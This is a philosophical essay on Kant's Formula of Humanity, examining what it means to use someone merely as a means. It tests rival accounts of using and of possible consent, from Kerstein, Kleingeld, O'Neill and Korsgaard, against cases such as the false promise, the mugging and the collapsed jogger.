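# Kant's Formula of Humanity: Is There a Workable Test for Treating Someone Merely as a Means?

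## Kant's formula, the false promise, and the cases a test must handle

Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity requires everyone to use humanity, in their own person and in everyone else's, always also as an end and never merely as a means. It is one of several versions he gave of the categorical imperative, his name for the supreme principle of morality. An imperative is categorical when it binds people whatever they want. The formula appears in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) at 4:429, the volume and page in the standard German edition.

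The formula is best known for its closing words, which forbid using people merely as means. Campaigners have invoked this ban against slavery, and Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020), notes its influence on the ethical codes that govern medical research. Samuel Kerstein's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Treating Persons as Means*, finds the same idea in arguments about management, criminal punishment, pornography and surrogate motherhood. Hardly anyone thinks that using people is wrong in itself. Customers use waiters to get dinner, for example, and waiters use customers to get tips. The word "merely" therefore has to distinguish wrongful uses from acceptable ones, but Kant wrote very little about how. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, whom Kerstein quotes, called the idea "both very important and very hard to pin down". Kleingeld proposed exact conditions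 in 2020, but *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (Kleingeld 2024), a reply to three critics, still describes the prohibition as difficult to spell out precisely.

### Humanity, ends and maxims

Kant's formula uses "humanity" in a special sense, not to mean the human species. In a note to his translation of Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Allen Wood explains it as the rational capacity to set ends, use means to them and organise them into a whole, and equates it with what Kant elsewhere calls rational nature. Kleingeld adds that the capacity can't be merely instrumental, because it includes setting moral ends. Richard Dean, in *The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself*, lists what exactly people must treat as an end among the basic questions that remain unsettled.

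This makes little difference to the tests, because ordinary adults have the capacity on any of these views, and Kant speaks interchangeably of using the humanity in a person and using the person. Kleingeld offers a comparison: someone who runs a single program on a computer can truly say "I am using my computer". Kant likewise holds that whoever uses a part of someone's body uses that person.

An "end" is ordinarily something a person aims to bring about, such as a finished house or a good meal, and its worth depends on somebody's wanting it. An end in itself, by contrast, already exists, and nobody may trade it for some further goal. Kant holds that things have only relative worth, as means, while persons are by their nature ends in themselves. Each person therefore limits what others may do in pursuit of their goals, whether or not anyone cares about that person.

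A maxim is the principle on which someone in fact acts, whereas a law is a principle on which everyone ought to act. In Kant's example of the false promise, the borrower's maxim is roughly that whenever he thinks he needs money, he will borrow it and promise to repay, knowing that he never will. Kant first uses the example to ask whether everyone could act on such a maxim, and answers that if everyone did, nobody would believe the promises. When he returns to it under the Formula of Humanity, he asks instead what the borrower is doing to the lender. Maxims are general, and a particular act can fit more than one of them. Kerstein remarks, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, that it is notoriously difficult to say precisely what Kant means by "maxim", which is a problem for any test that relies on maxims.

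### Two halves and four examples

The formula has a positive half, always to use humanity as an end, and a negative half, never to use it merely as a means. (Some translators write "treat" instead of "use", and Kleingeld thinks the difference is important.) Kant applies the formula to four examples at 4:429-430, and he does not find the same fault in all four people.

Kant's first example is a man in misery who considers suicide. Kant holds that the man would be using himself merely as a means to keeping his condition tolerable until the end of his life. The second is the borrower, who would use the lender merely as a means. The third man uses nobody but neglects his talents, which might leave humanity intact as an end but does nothing to advance it. The fourth also uses nobody but refuses to help people in need. Kant writes that humanity could survive if nobody contributed to anyone else's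 happiness, provided that nobody deliberately took anything away from it either. But this man gives humanity no positive support, because he doesn't try, as far as he can, to further the ends of others.

Every test must respect this sorting. A test for mere use that condemns the man who refuses help is wrong by Kant's own standard, because the man isn't using anyone, however badly he behaves. Passing the test also doesn't make an act permissible. As Kerstein points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can respect the prohibition and still act wrongly, for instance by showing contempt for a person he isn't using. Wood has argued that the prohibition adds nothing to the rest of the formula, though Kleingeld replies that Kant's pairing of the examples would then be unintelligible.

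The suicide example raises a puzzle that the debate over tests has mostly set aside. Most tests depend on some form of agreement by the person used, but it is hard to see how a man could fail to consent to his own plan. Kant evidently thinks this can happen. Kleingeld notes that Kant describes using oneself merely as a means as an inner disagreement, a self-betrayal that one's own conscience repudiates. In later work, Kant says that people who lie use themselves merely as means, and Kerstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds it difficult to understand how lying to someone else does that. Kleingeld and Kerstein therefore consider only the use of other people. That restriction is reasonable, but it leaves the first of Kant's four examples unexplained. Samuel Kahn, in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, takes Kant's remarks on self-use as evidence that he never meant the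 prohibition to depend on consent.

### Two sentences about a lender

Most proposed tests go back to two sentences in which Kant explains what is wrong with the false promise. These sentences are part of his most detailed published discussion of the prohibition on treating someone merely as a means.

In the first sentence Kant writes that a man planning a lying promise "will see at once" that he would be using another merely as a means. The borrower is to discover this in his own deliberation, before he acts, and Kant seems to expect him to do so without asking what the lender thinks. Kant's reason is that the borrower would use the lender "without the latter containing at the same time the end in himself". "The end" is what the borrower is after, and to contain it is apparently to have it as one's own end too. Kant is not repeating here that the lender is an end in himself, though the wording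 can suggest it. In an honest loan, the lender takes on the borrower's end of having the money for a while. But the dishonest borrower means to keep the money, and the lender hasn't taken on that end because he doesn't know about it.

The second sentence begins with "For", so Kant is offering a reason. The lender "cannot possibly assent to my mode of acting towards him" and therefore cannot contain the end of the action. Kahn separates these two claims into a consent condition and an end-containment condition, and suggests that writers have mostly pursued consent because it is the more familiar idea. The inference from the first claim to the second is open to doubt. A rich uncle might be happy for his nephew to keep the money and still have no chance to assent to the lie. He seems to share the end without being able to agree to the conduct, which Kant's inference rules out.

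Kant adds that the conflict is more obvious in attacks on people's freedom and property. Whoever commits them, he writes, overlooks that the victims are beings who must be able to contain in themselves "the end of the very ...". So the idea has to cover robbery and assault as well as false promises.

Kleingeld lists three things the lender might have to agree to: the borrower's action, his maxim, and the use he wants to make of the lender. "My mode of acting towards him" could mean any of them, and a lender can agree to one without agreeing to another. For example, he may entirely approve of his neighbour's maxim of borrowing when short and repaying promptly, but still refuse to be used in this way by turning down this particular loan.

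Kleingeld's other question is what kind of agreement matters. The lender has not actually consented to what is going on. He also cannot consent or refuse, because the borrower hides the real proposal from him, and it would normally be irrational for him to consent if he knew. Since all three are true of him at once, Kant's only worked example of using other people cannot show which of these failures makes the use wrongful. This largely explains why the debate has lasted.

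"Cannot" is just as slippery. Kerstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out three ways of taking it when the question is whether the lender can share the borrower's end:

- The impossibility is logical. To make a loan is to expect repayment, so nobody can make one while sharing the end that the money never come back.
- The borrower's behaviour prevents the lender from choosing whether to contribute to the end.
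- Sharing the end would be practically irrational for the lender, who needs his money for the rent and the groceries.

All three deliver the right verdict on an ordinary lender. They part ways over other people in other situations.

Kant may not even be talking about consent. His verb is *einstimmen*, which Kleingeld translates as "consent to", the Cambridge translation as "agree to", and Wood as "be in harmony with". Kahn collects twenty passages in which Kant uses the verb or its relatives, and judges that "consent" would be strained or nonsensical in sixteen of them. In one of the sixteen, the imagination works in *Einstimmung* with the lawfulness of the understanding, neither of which can consent. In another, which concerns the prohibition itself, Kant requires every will to be in *Einstimmung* with the autonomy of the rational being it uses.

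Kahn claims only that the evidence supports a presumption against "consent". In another passage on the same list, Kant asks whether an entire people could give its *Einstimmung* to a law, and there the word comes very close to consent. The lender is in a similar position to the people, since someone else has made a decision about him and the question is whether he could go along with it. Still, a reader who builds a whole theory on the English word "consent" should know how much the translator has contributed.

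### What a workable test needs

A test presented as Kant's needs support in what he wrote. At a minimum, it should fit his two sentences about the lender and how he sorts his four examples.

A workable test should also give a definite answer, and many readers doubt that the prohibition can. Kleingeld cites Russ Shafer-Landau, whose widely used introduction to ethics raises the problem of the prohibition's "vagueness", and Henry Allison, who wrote that the formula "seems more like an exhortation than a practical guide".

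The test's answers must also be believable. A test gives a false positive when it counts an innocent use of someone as wrongful, and a false negative when it counts a wrongful use as innocent. Requiring no errors of either kind would be too strict, because people disagree about some cases, and precise conditions tend to conflict somewhere with the everyday notion of "just using" someone. A few errors in borderline cases may be tolerable, but an error about a clear case such as a mugging is not.

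Finally, a test must not presuppose the verdict it is meant to deliver. Suppose someone proposes that people use others merely as means whenever they use them wrongly. This test would always give the right verdict, but it would be useless, because one must already know whether a use is wrong in order to apply it. A test that appeals to the victim's rights or dignity can be partly circular in the same way, though less obviously. Kerstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that such a test is only as illuminating as the moral notions it invokes.

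Whether an error refutes a test depends on whether the test gives a sufficient condition, a necessary condition, or both. If F is a sufficient condition, every use with feature F is a case of using someone merely as a means. A false positive refutes that claim, but a false negative doesn't, because the claim doesn't cover uses that lack F. If F is a necessary condition, nobody uses another merely as a means unless the use has F, so a false negative refutes the claim and a false positive doesn't. A test stated with "if and only if" makes both claims, so either kind of error refutes it. Read strictly, Kant's second sentence offers a sufficient condition at most. The lender can't assent, so the borrower uses him merely as a means. It doesn't follow that people who can assent, or who do, aren't being used merely as a means.

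It also matters whether an author is interpreting Kant or reconstructing him. An interpreter must account for Kant's beliefs, including his view that unmarried people who have sex use each other merely as means even when both are willing. Kahn uses this view to object to consent readings, while allowing that Kant may well be mistaken about sex. Someone who wants a defensible Kantian principle can drop the view.

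The freedom to revise carries the risk that the result will no longer be about using people. On Japa Pallikkathayil's reconstruction, which Kerstein reports in his notes for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one treats another merely as a means by violating her rights or by expressing a denial of her equal standing. A fleeing criminal who shoves a bystander aside would therefore treat her merely as a means, even though he isn't using her. Kerstein objects that all of Kant's own examples involve using someone.

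### Eight cases

The eight cases below are for checking each test. The usual verdict is that someone uses another person merely as a means in the first four, but that nobody does in the last four.

1. The false promise. Kant's borrower obtains money by promising a repayment that he knows will never come.
2. The mugging. A stranger with a gun threatens a passer-by to get $100 out of her. Kerstein's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes it as a clear case of mere use, and it falls squarely under the attacks on freedom and property that Kant mentions.
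3. The surgeon. Five patients urgently need different organs. A surgeon kills a healthy person who has come in for routine tests, against that person's will, and saves all five. The case comes from Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977).
4. The mother. A woman of modest means can't afford a good education for her children. A rich man offers to pay for excellent schools if she will serve as his personal slave, and she accepts. Nancy Davis published the example in 1984.
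5. The jogger. A passer-by finds a jogger collapsed in the park, unconscious and not breathing, and gives her CPR. Kleingeld points out a tacit assumption, that the jogger is carrying no instructions about her treatment. Kerstein is among those who have used the case against consent tests.
6. The competitor. A player sets out to beat her opponent and become top player of the year, and she breaks none of the rules. The opponent wants the same title, and only one of them can have it. This is Kerstein's example, from 2009.
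7. The coats. Someone looks out of the window to see whether pedestrians are wearing coats, and dresses accordingly. A close relative is G. A. Cohen's example from 1995, in which a person positions herself so that somebody else's body keeps the light out of her eyes.
8. The arrest. A police officer arrests a man who objects to it. To keep the case clean, Kleingeld supposes that the people under arrest are convicts who escaped after a fair trial. An officer who frames an innocent person to prevent riots is another matter, and does use that person merely as a means.

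The verdicts are not equally secure. Kant himself supplies the first, and hardly anyone disputes the second. The verdict on the surgeon also has some textual support, since Kleingeld finds that Kant condemns even removing a tooth to transplant it into another person's mouth. The verdict on the mother is the least secure. Kerstein, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports only that some people find it implausible to clear the rich man. He doesn't deceive her, and if coercion means threatening to leave someone worse off than she would have been without the encounter, he doesn't coerce her either. A reader who thinks he does nothing wrong won't see clearing him as a flaw in a test.

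The mother's case also shows why a test can't simply look for agreement. She agrees with full information, and the usual verdict still goes against the man who uses her. In the innocent cases, the person being used hasn't fully agreed, for a different reason each time. The jogger can't answer. The pedestrians don't know that anyone is looking at their coats. The opponent agreed to compete but doesn't share the aim of her own defeat. The man under arrest has heard the proposal and said no.

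Kant left a hint about that last case in a footnote to the false-promise passage. There he explains why the Golden Rule, in its negative form of not doing to others what one doesn't want done to oneself, cannot replace his own principle. One of his reasons is that a criminal could use the rule to argue against the judge who punishes him. A reading of the prohibition that makes an arrest wrongful whenever the suspect refuses would let the criminal make much the same argument.

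## When one person counts as using another

Treating a person merely as a means requires using her. Kleingeld calls this trivial but notes that people sometimes overlook it. Someone who isn't using anybody therefore doesn't need to pass a test of consent or shared ends. But philosophers disagree about what using someone involves, even in simple cases such as a rescue and a theft.

### From benefit to intended presence

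Benefiting from someone isn't enough to count as using them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein takes this point from Robert Nozick and gives the example of a runner who enjoys the singing of a stranger walking by. She gains something from the stranger but doesn't use him. Kleingeld imagines a man who wants food but is asleep. A friend buys it for him on her own initiative. She contributes to one of his ends, but he can't be using her, because he isn't doing anything.

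Acting towards someone isn't enough to count as using her either, since a man who frowns at an approaching stranger may only be showing that she is unwelcome. In *Treating Others Merely as Means*, Kerstein (2009) proposed that an agent uses another person if and only if he intentionally does something to her in order to secure one of his ends, or as part of securing it. By this definition, a passenger uses a bus driver by boarding her bus to get across town, and a wife uses her husband if she lies to him to keep his birthday party a surprise. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers, foreseeing that bystanders will come to harm, doesn't use the bystanders, because he doesn't intentionally do anything to them.

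This definition covers too much. Suppose a small child is about to fall through the railing of a concert-hall balcony, and an usher pushes a spectator aside to reach the child. The usher intentionally does something to the spectator for the sake of an end, so by the 2009 definition she uses him. But he is in her way, and his presence only slows her down. Kerstein's 2013 definition, which he reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore adds a second condition. An agent uses another if and only if she intentionally does something to or with the other to realise her end, and also intends the other's presence or participation to contribute to that end. The usher doesn't intend the spectator's presence to contribute to saving the child, so she doesn't use him.

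The second condition also changes other verdicts. A woman who punches a mugger to get out of his grip uses him by the 2009 definition but not by the 2013 one, since his presence is what she is trying to escape. The competitor, one of the standard cases, becomes hard to classify. She needs somebody to beat, which suggests that she uses her opponent, but if the opponent failed to turn up, she would win the title by default and still have what she wanted. Someone who checks the pedestrians' coats does rely on their being there, so she counts as using them, and a test will have to show on other grounds that she does not treat them merely as means.

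Under the narrower definition, the prohibition also covers fewer acts. Mieth and Rosenthal (2022), in *Blind Spots in the Formula of Humanity*, distinguish treating someone as a means from treating her as an obstacle. They argue that someone who kills, threatens or slanders a rival to get a job or a house is removing an obstacle rather than using a tool, because he needs her out of the way. This fits how most people would use the word "use", but it fits awkwardly with Kant's remark that attacks on freedom and property use people merely as means. A man who locks a rival bidder in a cellar until the auction is over attacks her freedom, but by Kerstein's 2013 definition he doesn't use her. Either Kant's remark was too sweeping, or his notion of use was wider than Kerstein's.

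### Using someone for her own good

The 2013 definition implies that a doctor who gives a patient life-saving treatment is using the patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Derek Parfit finds this implausible, because treating people for their own good isn't using them. Ordinary speech supports Parfit's view, since nobody would say that a mechanic who pulls at the parts of a car is using the car to repair it.

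Defenders of the definition point to a doctor who enrols a patient in a study of a new drug, hoping to improve his condition. She seems to be using him, even though she is trying to help. Parfit could perhaps answer that she uses him for the study and treats him for his illness. It is harder to separate using from treating in another of Kerstein's examples, where a doctor takes a vein from a patient's leg to repair the patient's heart. The doctor clearly uses the vein and so, on Kant's view of body parts, uses the patient, but does so entirely for the patient's own good. If Kant is right, it is possible to use someone while helping them.

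Paulus Kaufmann has a more general proposal, which Kerstein reports in his notes for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An agent doesn't use another person if her ultimate aim is some state of that person, good or bad. This gives Parfit's verdict on the life-saving doctor. It also implies that the doctor who takes the vein isn't using the other person, and neither is the wife who lies about the party, provided that all she wants is her husband's pleasure. But it also implies that a torturer who wants only his victim's suffering isn't using her. Mieth and Rosenthal likewise hold that people who harm others for its own sake don't treat them as means. They call the victims "negative ends", since the harm is itself the goal. Sadism would then be a grave wrong that the mere-means prohibition doesn't cover.

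### What the user has in mind

Kleingeld defines using from the user's point of view. An agent uses another person as a means if and only if, in the practical reasoning behind the action, the other person serves to realise or promote the agent's ends. In her example, a woman at a muddy music festival sits down in the dark on a man in a drunken coma, mistaking him for a large bag. Kleingeld holds that the woman is not using the man, because as far as she knows she is using a bag, even though an onlooker might say she is using him as a seat.

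Kleingeld bases this on Kant's text. The Formula of Humanity is an instruction to the agent about how to act, and when Kant applies it he describes people by what they will and have in mind. But Kerstein's 2013 definition leads to the same conclusion about the festival, since the woman doesn't intentionally sit on a man or intend a man's presence to keep her dry. The example counts against a cruder view, on which only the outward facts matter.

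The agent's reasoning also determines which half of the formula he violates. In her 2024 reply to critics, Kleingeld discusses Oliver Sensen's example of a mine whose chemical runoff poisons a neighbour's well. If the owner deliberately used the neighbour's property as a convenient dump, without asking her and out of self-interest, he used her merely as a means. If he caused the same damage through negligence, because he didn't care what happened to her, he didn't use her, but he still violated the formula by failing to promote her humanity as an end.

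### "Use" and "treat"

Kleingeld also blames a translation for some of the trouble with the prohibition. Kant's verb in the formula is *brauchen*, "to use". H. J. Paton and Lewis White Beck, two leading Kant scholars of the mid-twentieth century, translated it as "treat", probably because "use as an end" sounds awkward. But Kant repeats the phrase in two later works, and Kleingeld takes it to mean using people in a way consistent with their standing as ends in themselves. "Treating" is broader, because it includes regarding people as potentially useful, or as one regards things, without using them. In her notes, Kleingeld acknowledges that Kant writes *behandeln*, "to treat", at least once. This barely weakens her argument, since using is one way of treating.

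The narrower verb "use" does remove some false problems. Lina Papadaki considered a person on a footbridge who can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people only by pushing a heavy man into its path. She concluded that this person would violate the prohibition whether or not he pushed the man. Kleingeld answers that letting the five die isn't using them, and Kerstein agrees.

Other readers draw different lessons from Kant's verb. Mieth and Rosenthal think "treat" is the better word, because an action can affect people whom the agent isn't using. They suggest that Kant wrote "use" throughout only because he wanted one verb for both means and ends. In *Treating Others as Means, but not Merely as Means*, Tatiana Patrone (2018) argues, partly from the way Kant uses *brauchen*, that the formula never allows anyone to use humanity as a means at all.

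Against Patrone, Kleingeld cites a passage in the *Metaphysics of Morals* where Kant says that an employer may make direct use of a servant as a means without infringing on the servant's personality. Patrone maintains that even in relationships where people acquire rights to one another, nobody treats humanity as a means. That reply depends on sharply distinguishing using a person from using the humanity in a person, but Kant speaks of the two interchangeably.

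### Whether the rescuer uses the jogger

Kleingeld's main example of a problem that comes from the translation is a collapsed jogger. A rescuer acts on a maxim of helping people in need. His end is to save the jogger's life, and his means is giving her CPR. Kleingeld says he isn't using the jogger, so he can't be using her merely as a means, even though she can't consent. Kleingeld calls the worry that he violates the prohibition "an artefact of an unfortunate translation".

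This seems to misdiagnose Kerstein's objection. Fahmy (2023), in *Never Merely as a Means*, points out that Kerstein distinguishes using from treating and that his objection doesn't depend on confusing them. The rescuer does use the jogger by either of Kerstein's definitions, because he intentionally presses on her chest to save a life and her presence is part of the plan.

Fahmy also doubts that Kleingeld's own definition supports her verdict. The jogger's body is part of the rescuer's plan, and Kleingeld accepts that using a person's body is using the person. Since the rescuer can't achieve his end without the jogger, it is hard to see why she doesn't serve that end in his reasoning.

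Kleingeld could reply that the jogger figures in the rescuer's reasoning as the person to be saved, not as a means of saving anyone, much as the car figures in the mechanic's. That difference is real and makes her verdict believable, but it isn't part of her definition, which depends on whether the other person serves the agent's ends and has no exception for the person the agent is trying to help. Fahmy quotes a slightly different definition from another of Kleingeld's articles, which requires the agent to believe that she can reach her end "mediately, by using another person as a means". The word "mediately" points towards the missing distinction, but the definition is circular because it relies on the idea of using a person to explain what using a person is.

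Kleingeld treats the arrest in the same way, arguing that if the officer's end is to arrest criminals in accordance with legal procedures, making the arrest achieves that end directly and isn't a means to it. Fahmy finds this no more satisfying than the verdict on the rescuer. Much depends on how we describe the officer's end. If she wants to keep the public safe, the convict resembles the spectator on the balcony, since his absence would suit her equally well. If she wants to frighten other criminals by making an example of him, she needs him, and it is natural to say that she uses him.

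Kleingeld originally relied only on the claim that the rescuer doesn't use the jogger. In 2024, she added that the rescuer may presume the jogger's consent, and she accepts that a rescuer who only wants to become famous does use the jogger. Anyone who adopts Kerstein's account of using will need a further argument like the one from presumed consent, or an appeal to what people owe to those who can't consent.

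### A bag from an unlocked car

Fahmy's other objection is that Kleingeld's definition misses ordinary theft. Suppose a thief opens an unlocked car and takes a shopping bag from the passenger seat. He needn't think about the owner at all, so she doesn't seem to serve any end in his reasoning. Yet Kant names attacks on property as clear violations of the prohibition, so a definition that implies thieves use nobody can't be his. Fahmy prefers Kerstein's 2013 definition, which in its full wording covers doing something to or with "some aspect of" the other person. Fahmy counts the owner's property, or the owner's right to it, as such an aspect.

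In her 2024 reply, Kleingeld says that this objection overlooks how property belongs to a person on Kant's theory. On her view, a thief who takes someone's bag uses that person, just as a thief who takes her kidney does. She means that body and property are both intimately related to the person, not that people own their bodies as they own their luggage. She adds that Fahmy herself endorses the idea of this close relation when defending Kerstein's definition.

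The reply is reasonable if the thief knows that the bag belongs to somebody, as thieves usually do. He then knowingly takes something of the owner's, whereas the woman at the festival doesn't know that anyone is underneath her. But the reply stretches Kleingeld's definition, because the owner plays no part in the thief's plan, which would succeed just as well if the bag were nobody's. By contrast, the borrower in Kant's example needs the lender to hand over the money, even though, as Mieth and Rosenthal observe, he would be just as happy to get it from a machine or find it in the street.

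Kerstein's definition also has to be stretched to cover theft, since few people would call a bag of shopping an aspect of its owner. Both definitions count theft as using someone only if we add the premise that using a person's belongings is using that person. The premise is reasonably Kantian, but ownership is a matter of rights, so anyone who applies the prohibition to theft must already know who is entitled to what. It is also unclear how far the premise extends. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein leaves open whether using cells or social media data that come from other people counts as using those people. If so, the prohibition applies to biobanks and technology companies.

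### People nobody is using

Kleingeld's emphasis on "use" creates a problem for the positive half of the formula. The same verb governs both halves. Martin Sticker argues in *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* (2022) that if this verb limits the prohibition to people we use, it must also limit the positive half to them. The formula would then give us no positive duties to anyone we weren't using. That can't be Kant's view, because the man in his fourth example does wrong by refusing to help people he isn't using.

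Sticker suggests dividing the formula, so that the prohibition concerns how we use people and the positive half concerns how we treat them. Kleingeld largely agreed in 2024. She still holds that the final clause is about using, but allows that "treating" or "regarding" may well describe the proper attitude to people as ends, since Kant also speaks of promoting humanity and harmonising with it.

This preserves the duty to help strangers, but it weakens the argument from translation. Kleingeld objected to "treat" because Kant wrote "use", but readers must now take that one verb broadly in one half of a sentence and narrowly in the other. The way Kant sorts his four examples is better evidence for the narrow reading of the prohibition, and it would support Kleingeld even if Kant had written "treat" throughout.

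## Possible consent: whether the other person has any chance to refuse

One proposal is that wrongful uses of people are wrong because the victim had no real chance to refuse. Onora O'Neill developed it in *Between Consenting Adults* (1985), starting from the fact that almost everyone condemns using people but few agree about what this involves. Christine Korsgaard relied on a similar test in *The Right to Lie* (1986) to explain why Kant thought every lie wrong.

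Kerstein gives a simple version of the test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone uses another person merely as a means if that person can't consent to the use, and people can consent only if they could prevent the use by withholding their agreement. The test doesn't depend on whether they have agreed or would agree. It states only a sufficient condition, so a person who can consent might still be used merely as a means.

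### Knowledge and power

According to Korsgaard, people can consent only if they know what is going on and have some power over it. They therefore cannot consent if deception takes away that knowledge or coercion takes away that power.

In the false promise, the lender can turn down the loan and keep his money, but he can't accept or reject the borrower's real plan, because the borrower hides it. If he says no because he happens to be short of cash, he avoids being cheated by luck, since all he has refused is a loan.

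Korsgaard then supposes that the lender knows the promise is a lie and wants the borrower to have the money anyway. If he says so and hands it over, he is making a gift and ignoring the promise, and if he keeps quiet, he is only pretending to accept it. Either way, he can't accept it as a promise once he knows it is false. This is how Korsgaard explains Kant's claim that the lender "cannot possibly assent". Her literal reading of "cannot" is the best textual support for the test, although she admits that Kant never spells out why assent is impossible.

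On the literal reading, the verdict also doesn't depend on the victim's feelings. Korsgaard imagines a thief who steals something its owner was planning to give him. The owner may care about him too much to be annoyed, but she had no say in the theft, and Korsgaard calls it a clear case of using someone as a mere means.

A mugger, by contrast, makes it clear to the passer-by that he wants her $100 and will hurt her if she refuses. She can still say no, but that won't stop him from taking the money by force. Kahn (2014), in *Defending the possible consent interpretation from actual attacks*, quotes O'Neill as saying that a maxim of coercion may be "brutally plain" and still deny victims the choice between consent and dissent.

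O'Neill says that people can dissent from an action only if they can "avert or modify" it by withholding consent, but this wording needs a small correction. In his notes for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein imagines a victim who persuades her mugger to settle for half her money. The victim has modified the mugging but has hardly had a chance to refuse it. Since O'Neill also holds that coercion always rules out dissent, Kerstein doubts that "or modify" reflects her considered view.

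A genuine chance to refuse also requires that the other person's refusal be respected. Pallikkathayil describes a murderer who asks whether he may shoot someone, is firmly refused, and shoots anyway. She thinks he satisfies the possible-consent test, because his victim could signal dissent. But Kahn points out that O'Neill had already dealt with this, writing that anyone who presses on after a refusal "undercuts any genuine possibility of refusing".

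Korsgaard also explains why having no say should matter. A tool is there for others to use and doesn't direct itself. Someone who uses force treats a person's body as a tool. A liar treats a person's reason like a machine, looking for the lever that will produce the response he wants. Korsgaard thinks this is why Kant found lying even worse than force.

### Agreeing to an act

Kerstein treats O'Neill and Korsgaard as defenders of a single test. In a note to his 2009 article, he says he leaves maxims out of O'Neill's version for simplicity and that, as far as he can tell, this makes no difference to his argument. Kleingeld separates the two versions by what the victim would have to agree to, which is the act for Korsgaard and the maxim behind the act for O'Neill. Kleingeld thinks Korsgaard's version condemns too little and O'Neill's too much.

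Kleingeld objects to Korsgaard's test using the case of a surgeon who kills a healthy patient for his organs. She takes Korsgaard to be asking whether the nature of the act makes agreement impossible. A false promise does make it impossible, because a lender who knows the truth can no longer accept the promise. But a radical altruist could agree to give up his organs and his life, and the surgeon would still be doing the same thing, killing one person to save five. Since agreement to this act is possible, Korsgaard's test implies that the surgeon doesn't treat the patient merely as a means, even if the actual patient refuses. If this is right, the test misses one of the clearest cases of mere use.

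In a note to *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kahn replies that, on Korsgaard's account, the nature of an action depends on the agent's maxim, so a surgeon who operates on a volunteer and a surgeon who ignores a refusal perform different kinds of action. Korsgaard's text supports him. She writes that "You cannot wrest from me what I freely give to you", and she condemns actions whose "nature and efficacy" depend on the other person's ignorance or powerlessness. Kleingeld considers only the nature of the act, but Korsgaard's criterion also covers its efficacy. The surgeon's plan for an unwilling patient fails that criterion because it works only because the patient can't stop it.

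This preserves the verdict on the surgeon, but it may also make far too many acts wrong. Nobody can agree to an act described as "doing this against her will", whatever the act is. Suppose a comedian imitates a politician who has begged her to stop. She is using him to get laughs, he can't agree to imitation against his will, and she can continue only because he is powerless to prevent it. Most people would still think she does him no wrong. The obvious difference is that the patient, unlike the politician, is entitled to stop what is being done, but Korsgaard's test was supposed to work without a prior list of entitlements.

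### Agreeing to a maxim

Kleingeld quotes O'Neill as writing that using another as a mere means is acting "on a maxim that the other cannot also adopt". Thomas Hill, another Kantian, defends a similar view. This version has less trouble with the surgeon, because O'Neill holds that people have no real possibility of refusing if the agent will ignore their refusal. A surgeon whose maxim is to take organs whatever their owner says therefore fails her test.

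Kleingeld objects that this version wrongly counts some people as using others merely as means when they aren't using anyone. Suppose a man whose maxim is never to help people in need lets a swimmer drown when he could easily save her. She wants help, so she can't agree to his maxim. By O'Neill's test he is using her merely as a means, although he isn't using her at all. Kant likewise says that the man in his fourth example, who also refuses to help, isn't using anyone.

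A defender might reply that the swimmer could agree but is unwilling to, whereas the lender was unable to agree. Kant remarks, in his footnote on the Golden Rule, that many people would gladly let others refuse to help them if they didn't have to help anyone themselves. But O'Neill explains possible consent as the power to prevent what is happening. The swimmer can't prevent the man from walking away, so on this account she is as unable to dissent as the victim of a mugging.

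O'Neill could require that the agent be using the other person, as Kerstein's version of the test already does. This would remove the counterexample, but it wouldn't fix her claim, which Kleingeld quotes, that acting on a maxim the other person can't adopt amounts to acting on a maxim one can't will as a universal law. Kant thinks nobody can will the maxim of never helping as a universal law either. So if O'Neill is right, the man who refuses to help belongs in the same group as the borrower, but Kant put them in different groups.

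O'Neill's best reply relies on a distinction within Kant's universal-law test, which Korsgaard explains in *The Right to Lie*. Some maxims can't be conceived as universal laws without contradiction, and acting on them violates a strict duty. Others can be conceived but not willed as universal laws, and acting on them violates a looser duty to adopt some end, such as other people's happiness. The false promise belongs to the first kind and the refusal to help to the second. O'Neill could equate mere use with acting on maxims of the first kind. But then the universal-law test would largely determine what counts as mere use, and asking whether the other person could refuse would add little.

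### How much of the plan to describe

Both versions depend on how we describe what the agent is doing. In an example from Kerstein's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a husband is planning a surprise party for his wife's birthday. To keep his wife from getting suspicious, he lies to his sister-in-law about where he will be one afternoon, since she would give the secret away. Whether the sister-in-law can agree to what he is doing depends on how much of it we describe, and the same is true of the lender and the false promise.

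| What we describe | The husband | The borrower |
|---|---|---|
| His words | He says that he will be at the dentist, knowing that he won't. She can't agree. | He says that he will repay the money on Friday, knowing that he won't. The lender can't agree. |
| His method | He deceives a relative to keep a party secret. She can't agree to this while the deception is working. | He gets money by a false promise. The lender can't agree. |
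| His aim | He wants to give his wife a happy surprise. She can agree. | He wants money when he is short of it. The lender can agree. |

The test clears the husband and condemns the borrower only if we judge the husband by his aim and the borrower by his method. Unless we have a reason to judge them differently, anyone who applies the test can get the answer he wants by choosing a suitable description of the act.

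Kahn sets out and defends O'Neill's reply that the test applies only to fundamental maxims. Nobody could give other people a say in every aspect of what he does, or even in every aspect he intends. O'Neill writes that friendly jokes and surprises "do not count as deceptions", although the same behaviour might be fraud or serious disrespect if it served a different maxim. The husband's fundamental maxim is presumably something like pleasing his wife, and his sister-in-law can agree to that.

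But then we need to know what makes a maxim fundamental. The fundamental maxim can't simply be the one that states the agent's aim, because the borrower's aim is innocent too. Nor does it help to say that the husband lies only because he has to, because the borrower would also be happy to get the money without lying.

O'Neill's account of deception gives her a better answer. Deception works, she argues, by showing the victim parts of a plan that misleadingly suggest an acceptable underlying proposal. The lender believes he is giving up his money for a while, and the lie conceals the main thing the borrower wants from him, which is to keep the money for good. The sister-in-law likewise doesn't know that her brother-in-law is using her to reassure his wife, but she could have agreed beforehand to the general practice of misleading relatives about birthday surprises.

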